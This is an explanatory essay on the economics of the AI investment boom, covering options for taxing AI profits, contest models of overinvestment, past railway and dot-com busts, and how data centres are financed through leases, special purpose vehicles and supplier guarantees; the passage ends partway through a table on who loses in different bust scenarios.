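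Governments rely heavily on taxing wages. In a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that the tax system would have to change if labour stopped being the economy's bottleneck. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and income from capital at 15%. If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 40%, tax revenue falls from 21% of national income to 19%. The government could raise taxes on capital to make up the difference. The main objection is that this discourages investment, which could also hurt workers, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can fall when there are fewer machines.

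A **tax on excess profits** would apply only to profits above a normal return. In the contract example with scarce computing, a 50% tax on the suppliers' extra $60 would raise $30 without changing the price that the law firm pays. But the prospect of earning that $60 encourages other companies to build more capacity, so the tax could prolong the shortage. Tax authorities would also struggle to distinguish rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

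A **tax on computing** is easier to calculate, but users may end up paying it. If labs compete and computing is plentiful, a $10 tax on each contract review raises the price by $10. Suppliers would bear the tax only while computing was scarce. A **land tax** avoids this problem because nobody can respond by producing less land, but it would capture little of the gain if most of the rent went to the owners of chips or models.

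Governments could also take **shares in AI companies through a public fund**. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to a fund that pays all adult citizens. The fund would own more than a fifth of each company within ten years. Shareholders would object to losing part of their holdings, and politicians might use the fund to influence companies or protect them from competitors. A fund that bought its shares on the market would avoid confiscation, but it would pay prices that already reflect expectations of large profits from AI. Taxpayers would share the losses in a bust.

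Governments could also **pay for AI models that anyone can use**. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such models benefit users directly and limit what private labs can charge. But keeping them competitive is expensive, and a public model that falls far behind the best private ones does little to lower what private labs charge.

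Finally, governments could **slow automation down or reserve some jobs for people**, such as judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that either policy can keep wages growing even when machines could technically do everything. But slowing automation means giving up a growing share of output, and a country that did it alone would still face competition from countries that did not.

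## Why can a useful technology still end in an investment bust?

Companies could build very useful AI and still lose money on it as a group, because each has a reason to invest more than is good for the group. Most proposals for sharing the profits from AI rely on there being profits to share.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models how a useful technology could still end in an investment bust. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. Each firm considers the customers it hopes to win but ignores its rivals' losses when those customers switch. As a result, total investment exceeds the efficient level, at which the last dollar spent adds a dollar of benefit to society.

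### A race for a fixed prize

A much simpler contest shows the mechanism. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend y can expect

profit = V × x / (x + y) − x

An extra dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by V × y / (x + y)², and it keeps spending until this falls to one dollar. If n identical firms all do the same, y equals (n − 1) × x, and each firm spends

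x = V(n − 1) / n²

For a prize of $100 billion, this gives:

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm spends | $25bn | $16bn |
| All firms together spend | $50bn | $80bn |
| Each firm's expected profit | $25bn | $4bn |

With more rivals, each firm spends less but total spending rises. If one of the five firms wins the whole prize, the other four lose $16 billion each.

The prize is $100 billion however much the firms spend, so each firm's last dollar raises its expected winnings by a dollar and lowers its rivals' by the same amount. Two firms would do far better to spend $1 billion each, because they would still have equal chances and each could expect a profit of $49 billion. But if one kept to that plan, the other could spend $9 billion, have a 90% chance of winning and expect a profit of $81 billion. A formal agreement to limit spending would probably also break competition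 law.

Goswami describes AI investment as a prisoner's dilemma. A large technology firm that falls behind may not survive, whereas one that builds too much only loses money, so every firm builds. Recognising the problem doesn't remove this incentive. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC in November 2025 that the investment boom had "elements of irrationality", and Alphabet's capital expenditure has roughly doubled since.

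### When extra computing is worth something

More computing lets customers do more, so data centres are not pure waste. In a slightly more detailed example, firms share the industry's revenue in proportion to the computing capacity they have built. Prices fall as capacity grows, so four times as much computing brings in only twice as much revenue. An investment that costs $100 billion, including a normal return, brings in $200 billion.

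| | One firm owns everything | Two rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100bn | $225bn | $324bn |
| Revenue | $200bn | $300bn | $360bn |
| Profit above a normal return | $100bn | $75bn | $36bn |
| The same, if revenue is half what firms expected | $0 | −$75bn | −$144bn |

A single owner would stop investing at $100 billion, because beyond that another dollar adds less than a dollar of revenue. Five rivals would together invest $324 billion. At that point, another dollar adds only 56 cents to the industry's revenue, but the firm that spends it still gains a dollar because it takes the other 44 cents from its rivals.

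When a new firm gains sales by taking customers from its rivals, economists call it business stealing. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in a 1986 paper, cited in *The AI investment race*, that business stealing can draw too many firms into a market.

The BIS model is more elaborate, and Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated it with company accounts and published deals. In its conservative baseline, AI investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level. It is about three times that level where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices lead to fewer extra purchases. Elasticity has a similar effect in the invented example. If four times as much computing tripled revenue instead of doubling it, five rivals would build 2.5 times as much as a single owner would, instead of 3.2 times.

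The five biggest builders were expected to spend $755 billion in 2026. About $250 billion of that would be excessive at a ratio of 1.5, and about $500 billion at a ratio of three. These figures are only rough guides, since not all of the money is for AI.

In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts, as in the last row of the table. All three industries suffer the same disappointment, but the single owner breaks even while the five rivals lose $144 billion. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a contest model from the same researcher to test commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025–2030. The industry's surplus shrinks as spending rises, and could turn negative if AI proves half as productive as expected and investors withdraw part of their funding.

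### Haste and debt

Racing also makes a bust more likely, because firms commit their money before they know what demand will be. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is equally likely to bring in $18 billion or $4 billion. A company that builds it now makes $1 billion on average, but half the time it loses $6 billion. If it could wait until demand was clear, it would build only in the good case and make $4 billion on average. But in a race, rivals may take the customers while it waits, so the company builds now.

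When chips and electricity are scarce, companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies. The BIS warns that these contracts leave companies more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

Debt makes the losses larger. Suppose two data-centre operators each paid $100 million for chips that, after a bust, will earn only $60 million over the rest of their lives. An operator with no debt keeps its chips and loses $40 million. The other has to repay a loan immediately, so it must sell. AI chips are specialised, and the companies best able to use them are other operators, many of which are also short of money. The indebted operator therefore gets only $30 million and loses $70 million. Its sale also lowers the price for the next seller and the value of chips that other borrowers have pledged to their lenders.

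Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described this kind of fire sale in 1992. In the BIS model, such fire sales are why losses grow with debt. The model also includes circular financing, which makes the firms' fortunes depend on one another.

### What would weaken the result?

The estimate of overinvestment depends heavily on assuming that a few firms win most of the market. If five firms competed for five equal positions, each would get one however little it spent, so there would be no race to invest. The assumption may fit the model labs, because a leading model costs so much to develop, although their leads have lasted only a few months. It fits the rental of interchangeable chips even less well.

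However, managers invest according to what they believe they can win. If they are competing for dominant positions that turn out not to exist, they will still have spent the money, and they will be more disappointed with the result.

The other major uncertainty is how much of the benefit goes to people who haven't invested. In the example with five rivals, suppose every customer pays the same price, although some would have paid much more. Under the assumed demand, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay, known as consumer surplus, equals the industry's revenue of $360 billion. Even after the rivals have invested $324 billion, customers are willing to pay 11% more for extra computing than it costs to provide. The efficient investment for society is therefore $400 billion, so the rivals have built slightly too little, even though they have built too much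 from their shareholders' point of view.

If demand then proves half as strong as expected, the firms lose $144 billion while users gain $180 billion. Society gains a net $36 billion, but would have gained more from a smaller build-out.

The surplus in the BIS's annual report is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service, so it leaves out these gains to users. The working paper's ratio of 1.5 is meant to compare investment with the benefit to society, which is much harder to measure. If the efficient level of investment were 50% higher than the paper estimates, the baseline overinvestment would disappear, and the ratio of three would fall to two.

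Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that private companies will invest too little in AI. Social networks become more valuable to each user as others join, which helps the biggest one dominate. AI models lack this advantage, so much of the value they create goes to the rest of the economy, and companies have less reason to invest in them. Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations supports this view. But the argument applies better to research than to another data centre, whose benefits others cannot copy.

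The argument that companies invest too little and the argument that they invest too much could both be right, with too little going to research and too much to chips. The two arguments have similar implications for investors. If most of AI's benefits go to users, the build-out is easier to justify as a benefit to society but harder to justify to the shareholders paying for it.

### British railways in the 1840s

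The BIS's annual report lists canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s as booms in which investors put more money into a real breakthrough than it could return.

Britain's early railways were busy and many paid good dividends, which encouraged investors to fund more of them. In 1846, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line, several times the length of the existing network. Much of it duplicated other companies' routes, because a company that let a rival reach a town first could lose the traffic permanently. Companies eventually built about 6,200 miles of the lines authorised between 1844 and 1846.

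Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between their 1845 peak and 1850. Many shareholders had paid only a small deposit, and the companies could demand the rest as construction went on. Someone who had put down £10 on a £100 share could therefore owe another £90 even after the share had lost much of its value. AI companies face a similar danger because they have promised to pay for future computing, which may be worth less by the time they owe the money.

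Contractors, ironmakers, engineers and lawyers had already collected their fees, and landowners had sold land for the routes at high prices. Passengers and manufacturers got faster, cheaper transport. The Economist notes that passengers still use much of the track, along with its tunnels and bridges.

### Telecommunications and dot-com shares

American telecommunications companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars laying about 80 million miles of optical fibre during the late 1990s boom. According to Goswami, 85–95% of it was unused, or "dark", at the peak, and demand took about a decade to catch up. That figure overstates the waste somewhat, because digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to lay more strands than are needed at first. But engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of existing cable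 just as new cable was arriving.

Shareholders and bondholders of the network companies bore much of the loss, but the companies' suppliers were hurt too. Cisco, which made equipment for directing internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $500 billion. When orders collapsed in 2001, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it could not sell. Its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025, although the company was profitable for most of that time.

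By 2003, sending data had become cheap enough to support businesses that would not have been viable at the old prices. Mihaljevic, an investment writer, gives the example of Netflix, which built a film-streaming service on broadband networks that telecommunications and cable companies had paid for.

The dot-com boom in internet shares happened at the same time, but ordinary shareholders supplied much more of the money. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose by 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then fell by 78% by October 2002, wiping out about $5 trillion of market value. At that low, an investor who had bought at the start and held on was still nearly 50% ahead, but one who had bought at the peak needed prices to rise to 4.5 times their level to break even.

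Even investors who chose the right company were not protected from the crash. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, though it became one of the great successes of the internet. Timing was also difficult. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the peak. Investors who sold at once missed an enormous rise, although the Nasdaq eventually fell below its level at the time of the warning.

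Investment banks had earned fees from selling the shares, and early backers who sold in time kept their gains. The crash left behind trained programmers, working software and companies that had learned what customers would buy online. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026), server capacity that seemed excessive in 2001 was essential by 2005. This is a less convincing defence of the original investment, because most servers bought in 2000 would have been obsolete by 2005, though the buildings and expertise probably stayed useful for longer.

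### How far does the comparison go?

These episodes show that a bust can follow a real breakthrough, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because historians remember them for ending badly. Cloud computing also required enormous investment before its revenue was certain, and it has made its biggest builders a great deal of money.

The largest investment booms haven't clearly had the worst endings. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) compared earlier booms in several countries and found that economic growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average when they ended. The sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, which was small relative to the economy. Japan's property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were much larger. This doesn't refute the BIS model, which compares larger and smaller versions of the same boom, because past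 booms also differed in many other ways that affected what happened afterwards.

In January, Aldasoro and colleagues used data up to mid-2025 to judge the AI boom to be half the size of the dot-com boom. That comparison is now out of date, since the five biggest American builders expected to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. By July, Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* was reporting that the AI race was on course to surpass earlier technology booms.

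#### Capacity in use

The most encouraging difference is that customers are already using the data centres. In Northern Virginia, the largest American market, less than 1% of rentable data-centre space was empty in 2024, according to Goswami. Anthropic was still paying extra for computing at short notice in 2026, which nobody was doing for fibre in 2001.

Goswami reports that many businesses use the AI chips they own less than half the time. Some of the demand for computing depends on investors, because OpenAI spends more than $2 for every $1 it earns. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to buy less computing even if its users wanted just as much.

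Full data centres today are weak evidence that the ones due to open in 2028 will fill. Britain's railways were also busy in 1844, but the lines authorised over the next few years ruined investors. In July, Goswami argued that companies were building for AI agents whose use had not yet grown enough to fill the planned capacity. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic then rose by nearly half in one quarter, so demand from agents may be arriving faster than he expected.

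#### Assets that age quickly

A railway embankment can last for more than a century and fibre for decades, but AI chips may be worth little after a few years. If the 2026 data centres stood idle for ten years, about as long as it took to absorb the surplus fibre, the chips would be worthless and buildings that last twenty years would have half their life left. Under the earlier split of 60% for chips and 40% for buildings, that would leave only a fifth of the original $755 billion investment.

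An AI bust would still leave power connections, buildings and trained models. Open-weight models would remain available even if their developers went bankrupt. But users would need working chips to run the models, so this boom would leave them with less than the railway boom did.

The short life of chips would help the surviving builders by ending a glut sooner. If chips lasted five years, their ages were evenly spread and nobody bought more, one-fifth of the original stock would go out of use each year. A surplus of half the stock would then be gone in two and a half years, even if demand didn't grow. Unused fibre, by contrast, stayed in the ground and held prices down for much longer.

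#### Builders with other income

WorldCom and Global Crossing depended on the networks they were building, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could write off many chips without going bankrupt. Goswami therefore compares Nvidia with Cisco, and the model labs with the indebted telecommunications companies. The second comparison fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose operations brought in more cash than it invested in the first half of 2026.

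Large profits make a company building data centres safer, but they don't make the data centres a good investment, and they let the company keep spending for longer. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) notes that some of the spending is defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose its existing customers. One company might sensibly spend $50 billion to protect $60 billion of future profit. But if all its rivals do the same, the customers may stay where they were, leaving each company $50 billion poorer than if none had spent the money.

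This protection is also weakening. Three of the biggest builders spent more cash than their businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, and *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues) describes the investment surge as increasingly financed by debt. As the builders borrow more, they more closely resemble the telecommunications companies of 2000, and their lenders stand to lose more alongside them.

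## How are the data centres financed, and who has promised to pay?

Until 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their construction with cash from their existing businesses, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026). They sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, then about $120 billion in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. Reuters reported in November that the Bank of England said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 as a whole.

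The Fed's count is wider because it also includes borrowing by smaller companies and by individual data-centre projects. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures from the Fed's November Financial Stability Report.

| Debt tied to advanced computing | 2023 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|
| Amount issued | $130bn | Over $680bn |
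| Average per month | $11bn | About $68bn |
| Share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies | Under 6% | About 31% |

Companies now owe more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing. The total is higher but hard to measure, because it also includes private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers made outside the banks and public bond markets.

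Debt makes a delay in AI revenue more dangerous, because companies have to repay lenders on fixed dates, whereas shareholders can wait. But borrowing doesn't show that a company is in trouble.

Some projects also borrow a larger share of their cost than the average. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection in which debt pays for about 40% of the $2.9 trillion of computing that hyperscalers need between 2025 and 2028. Hyperscalers mostly buy the chips with their own money, while outside lenders pay for buildings and power equipment, often covering 70–80% of the cost. For example, a $100 project might consist of $65 of chips, which the hyperscaler buys with cash, and a $35 building with an 80% loan. Debt is only 28% of the project's cost, but the lender has a claim on the building alone and loses money if the building's value falls by more than $7.

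### Borrowing on a tenant's credit

A new company with an unfinished building and no customers would struggle to borrow billions of dollars cheaply. It can do so if a hyperscaler promises to pay the rent. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

1. A hyperscaler and an investment firm set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake.
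2. The hyperscaler signs a lease on the data centre before anyone has finished building it.
3. The vehicle borrows most of the construction cost from investors, who lend because they expect the hyperscaler to pay its rent.
4. If the lease is shorter than the loan, the hyperscaler may add a residual value guarantee. This is a promise to cover the shortfall if the data centre is later worth less than an agreed amount.
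5. Once the data centre opens, the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. The vehicle's owners keep what is left.

The lenders can claim the rent, the building and any payment under the guarantee, but they have no general claim on the hyperscaler's other assets. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has taken on an obligation much like debt without recording it as debt.

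The lease largely determines how safe the bond is. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that works on these deals, explains that a bond's rating follows the tenant's rating when rent starts on a fixed date, the lease lasts as long as the bond, and the tenant or its parent company backs the payments.

Model labs can use the hyperscalers' creditworthiness indirectly. Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not support such large projects on their own. When a lab rents from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler owes the landlord whether or not the lab pays. This gives the lender some protection if the lab fails, and the hyperscaler takes on that risk.

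### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced the best-known deal of this kind, for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings, power, cooling and network connections cost about $27 billion. The project's special purpose vehicle, Beignet Investor, issued $27.3 billion of debt, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*.

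That budget excludes the chips. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for typical costs, computing equipment for a campus of Hyperion's size (2.064 gigawatts) would cost about $58 billion. He estimates that debt covers about 90% of the venture's own investment, whereas Meta's leverage ratio was about 25% at the end of 2025.

Meta's first lease starts in 2029 and lasts four years. Meta can renew it four times, which would extend it to 2049, when the bond matures. At each renewal date, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. The venture would then offer whatever Meta leaves for sale, and Meta would have to pay any shortfall from the guaranteed value, up to a cap. The guarantee lasts 16 years, until the last renewal date.

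Suppose the guaranteed value after eight years is $20 billion. If Meta leaves and the campus sells for $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion. If it sells for $21 billion, Meta pays nothing. The lenders get their money back in both cases, as long as the cap is high enough and Meta can pay.

Meta has also taken on much of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post about the deal by findvalue23, Meta has to start paying rent on 1 June 2029 even if the campus is late, though it would get credits back over time. Meta also has to cover any costs above 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture would pay for the first $1.35 billion of overruns and Meta for the rest.

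The project should have about $1.12 of cash for each $1 of interest and principal due, so an 11% fall in its cash would leave it with nothing to spare. If it repaid $27.3 billion in equal yearly amounts over 20 years at 6.58%, the bond's yield, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and receive about $2.8 billion, leaving about $300 million.

That thin margin would be more worrying if Hyperion rented to many small customers, since market rents can easily fall by 11%. Meta is contracted to pay Hyperion's rent even if the computers stand idle. The margin would matter most at a renewal date. If Meta gave up a fifth of the campus and its rent fell in proportion, the remaining rent would not cover the debt payments, and lenders would depend on the sale and the guarantee.

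Another deal shows how much the tenant matters. KBRA, a rating agency, rated $14 billion of notes for a data centre in Michigan BBB, four steps below S&P's A+ for Hyperion. The Michigan deal has two advantages over Hyperion: KBRA expects the project to have slightly more money for each $1 due, at $1.14, and repayment doesn't depend on anyone renewing a lease. But its tenant is Oracle, which has a much weaker credit rating than Meta. The comparison is not exact because different agencies rated the two deals.

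Meta pays extra to keep the debt separate. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the bond's yield was at least 1 percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. That adds more than $5 billion of interest over the bond's life, which Meta covers through higher rent. In return, Meta can leave every four years and reports less debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks reporting less debt is worth more to Meta than the extra interest, because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might pay less for its shares if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure.

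### Is it Meta's debt?

Under American accounting rules, a company doesn't record a lease until it starts using the asset. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains that it can also leave out possible renewals until they are "reasonably certain" and a residual value guarantee until a payment is "probable". Meta can therefore promise either to keep renting the Hyperion data centre or to compensate the project's lenders, without recording either commitment as a liability.

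The two largest rating agencies disagree about whether this makes sense. S&P doesn't count the guarantee as part of Meta's debt, because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's thinks the accounting doesn't match the economics of the deal, and may count such promises as debt when it rates a company. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but found it "especially challenging" to decide whether Meta should have included the vehicle in them.

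Van Nieuwerburgh argues that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise, because Meta must either renew its lease or pay out on the guarantee. This is slightly overstated, since Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus were worth more than the guaranteed amount.

But Moody's has the better argument, because Meta is most likely to leave when computing is plentiful and cheap. Other companies would then have little use for a vast data centre in rural Louisiana either, so it would probably sell for far less than today's appraisal, making the guarantee expensive when Meta is most likely to need it.

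Meta has since announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock takes 80%, investors lend $12.5 billion, and Meta again gets a four-year lease that it can renew four times. The guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion and falls over time.

### When suppliers back their customers

Nvidia, Broadcom and Google also use their financial strength to help customers borrow or buy. Some of these deals are circular, meaning that a supplier funds its own customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products.

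Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although nobody who uses AI has paid anything. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect exchanged them for shares it values at $10 billion. The shares may prove an excellent investment, but other investors can learn very little about demand for chips from the sale, because the seller provided the money.

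Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a more complicated deal, in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform. The vehicle buys more than a gigawatt of systems built around Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom guarantee it? |
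|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then has to cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. It does not cover the B lenders, who have to wait until the others have been repaid.

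Broadcom provides a guarantee instead of cash, so this arrangement is less circular than the $10 billion example. But the guarantee helps Anthropic obtain the systems, and Broadcom benefits from the sale. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do. If the guarantee explained the whole difference, it would save up to $660 million a year on the A2 debt. The true saving is smaller because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

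Google designs the chips for five planned data centres, guarantees part of the rent on them and owns part of Anthropic. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the sites and will lease them to Fluidstack, which will supply the space to Anthropic. At one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer in exchange for its support.

Such deals make it hard to tell how much computing customers would buy without help. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." An order from Anthropic adds to the expected sales of Broadcom and Google, but part of that order may exist only because the two companies made the borrowing cheaper. Investors may be counting one customer three times if they treat the lab's order, the chip supplier's sales forecast and the data centre's lease as separate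 signs of strong demand.

Still, demand can be real even when suppliers help finance it. Car makers have lent to their customers for about a century, and those customers use the cars. Investors lent $4.5 billion against Anthropic's payments and the equipment without a guarantee, which is decent evidence that they thought the company could pay. Anthropic also has revenue from thousands of business customers. OpenAI's orders are harder to interpret because it spends far more than its users pay.

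The bigger problem is that suppliers can lose twice if demand for AI computing collapses. Broadcom would sell fewer chips and might also have to pay out on its guarantee, just as the equipment securing the loan lost value. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of their chips as well, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report. The Fed concluded that large technology companies may be much more exposed to a downturn than the debt on their balance sheets suggests.

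### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave has no advertising business to fall back on, so its lenders depend heavily on a few customer contracts. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its March 2025 share sale. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts protect lenders if a customer needs less computing than it expected, but lenders could still lose money if the customer cannot pay.

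CoreWeave has since won large orders from OpenAI and Meta. In November 2025, it told investors that no customer accounted for more than about 35% of its unfulfilled orders, down from 85% at the start of that year. It now relies less on any single customer, but Microsoft also rents computing to OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI could reduce both companies' demand for CoreWeave's computing.

Contracts can also end before the debt is due. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave's contracts had an average length of about four years. In May 2025 it sold $2 billion of bonds that mature in 2030 and pay 9.25% interest. A four-year contract that began in 2024 would end in 2028, and CoreWeave would then have to find another customer for the chips or repay the bonds from other income.

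A hypothetical neocloud borrows $100 million at 10% to buy chips and repays $26.4 million a year for five years. A customer pays it $45 million a year for the first four years, which leaves $3.6 million a year after loan payments and $15 million in running costs. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes the final $26.4 million payment. If the ageing chips now rent for half as much, they bring in $7.5 million after running costs, and the neocloud is almost $19 million short. Repaying the loan over four years would have avoided this shortfall, but would have required a higher rent from the first customer.

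PREA's *Where Are They Now?*, an interview in a magazine for property investors, identifies revenue that doesn't match debt and loans secured on chips as two industry weak points. The Anthropic deal also has mismatched leases, since Anthropic leases its chips for five years while Fluidstack's first lease at one of the data centres lasts ten. Halfway through the data-centre lease, somebody will have to pay for new chips or keep paying rent on a building full of old ones.

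### Three trillion dollars or four?

In November 2026, the Fed and the ECB each added up the promises that large technology companies had made but not recorded as debt. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the two totals.

| | Fed | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3tn | Over $4tn |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic |
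| What it counts | Over $1tn of signed leases that have not started, and over $2tn of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Total off-balance-sheet commitments |
| Date | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |

The $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay probably explains much of the difference between the two central banks' counts. But that figure may include promises made after the ECB's cut-off date, and the banks used different methods, so its close match with the difference may be partly luck. Neither count includes OpenAI or the neoclouds.

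The seven companies' recorded debt should pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, according to Barr. The Fed's count of their promised payments not recorded as debt is about four times as large, but the Fed warns that the figures are "not directly comparable", partly because it counts future payments in full. For example, a promise to pay $50 billion a year for 20 years adds $1 trillion to the count, though a company that could earn 6% on its money would need only about $573 billion today to make all those payments.

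The ECB's method also counts some dollars more than once. If Anthropic promises Google $10 billion for computing, and Google promises Broadcom $6 billion for the chips it needs, the method would count $16 billion. But Google could use Anthropic's money to pay Broadcom, so customers need to provide only $10 billion to keep both promises.

More importantly, the companies will get something for most of their money. If Microsoft has promised to pay $10 billion for computing that turns out to be worth $7 billion, it loses $3 billion, but the count includes the full $10 billion. A guarantee costs nothing unless the company it covers defaults. If Anthropic has a 10% chance of defaulting on its leased chips, and Broadcom would then have to pay half of its $29 billion maximum, Broadcom's expected loss is about $1.5 billion.

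The expected loss matters, but so does the chance that these promises all cause losses at the same time. A fall in demand for AI would make Microsoft's spare computing capacity less valuable, a default by Anthropic more likely and Meta's guarantee more expensive. The totals of $3 trillion and $4 trillion are best read as rough measures of how much spending the companies have already promised. They are far above any sensible estimate of the expected loss, but they show why a bad outcome could be costly for all the companies.

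### Are these just ordinary bills?

The companies' defenders can reply that most of these promises are for the companies' own leases and orders. An airline that has ordered 100 aircraft has also made a large promise, and people don't generally accuse it of hiding debt.

Meta's accounts largely support this. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 lists $349 billion of contracts it cannot cancel, mostly for cloud computing from other companies and for its own technical infrastructure, according to BTW Media. It also has $279 billion of lease commitments. By comparison, the El Paso guarantee can cost it at most about $13 billion. Even if the Hyperion guarantee could cost as much as the project's entire debt, the two guarantees would total around $40 billion, about 6% of those contracts and leases combined.

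Leases also make up a large part of what the other hyperscalers have promised. Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, twice as much as a year earlier. More than two-thirds was not yet on their balance sheets. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to suppliers are likewise orders for its own business. Guarantees for weaker companies may make up a larger share of total commitments at Nvidia and Broadcom than at Meta, but the documented deals are worth tens of billions of dollars.

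The reply is therefore mostly right about what the promises are for, but that doesn't make them safe. A company may never have to pay out on a guarantee, but it has to pay for its own leases and orders even if its customers disappear. Meta's contracts and leases total more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. If AI revenue disappointed, Meta could quickly cancel future projects, but it would have to keep paying for its existing contracts and leases for years.

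When a data centre opens, its lease moves onto the tenant's balance sheet. The ECB expects that if earnings were also disappointing, measures of debt and credit ratings would deteriorate. IFR judged in March that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had plenty of room to borrow more. Oracle had much less, with a rating two steps above junk, a grade of debt that many investors are not allowed to hold.

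## Who would lose and who would gain in a bust?

Companies that have promised years of rent and chip orders would lose money in any bust. Who else loses, and whether anyone gains, depends on why AI revenue fell short. There are three main possibilities:

- AI stalls. Models stop improving, or customers find that they don't help much, so demand for computing is lower than expected.
- Prices collapse. AI works and people use a great deal of it, but competition cuts prices before investors have recovered their costs.
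- Funding dries up. AI works and might have repaid the investment eventually, but lenders and shareholders stop supplying money first.

Suppose a data-centre owner expects $1 billion of rent a year and $400 million of running costs, including $300 million for electricity. If AI stalls and the owner can rent out only half its machines, it takes in $500 million. Switching off the other half saves $150 million of electricity, so the owner keeps $250 million after running costs. If AI works but prices collapse, the owner may rent out every machine at half the expected rent. It again takes in $500 million but still pays $400 million in running costs, so it keeps only $100 million. The owner does worse in this second case, although its customers get twice as much computing for the same money. In a real stall, owners of idle machines would also cut their rents, so the difference would probably be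 smaller.

If funding stops, an unfinished data centre earns nothing, but a finished one may do well because rivals have cancelled their projects and computing stays scarce. Its tenant still needs customers, because a tenant that was paying the rent with investors' money would run short when the funding stopped.

| | AI stalls | Prices collapse | Funding dries up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Orders fall and may not recover | Orders fall as customers' profits shrink, but heavy use supports some demand | Orders fall suddenly but can recover |
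| Finished data centres | Partly empty | Busy, but earn too little | Earn well if tenants have paying customers |
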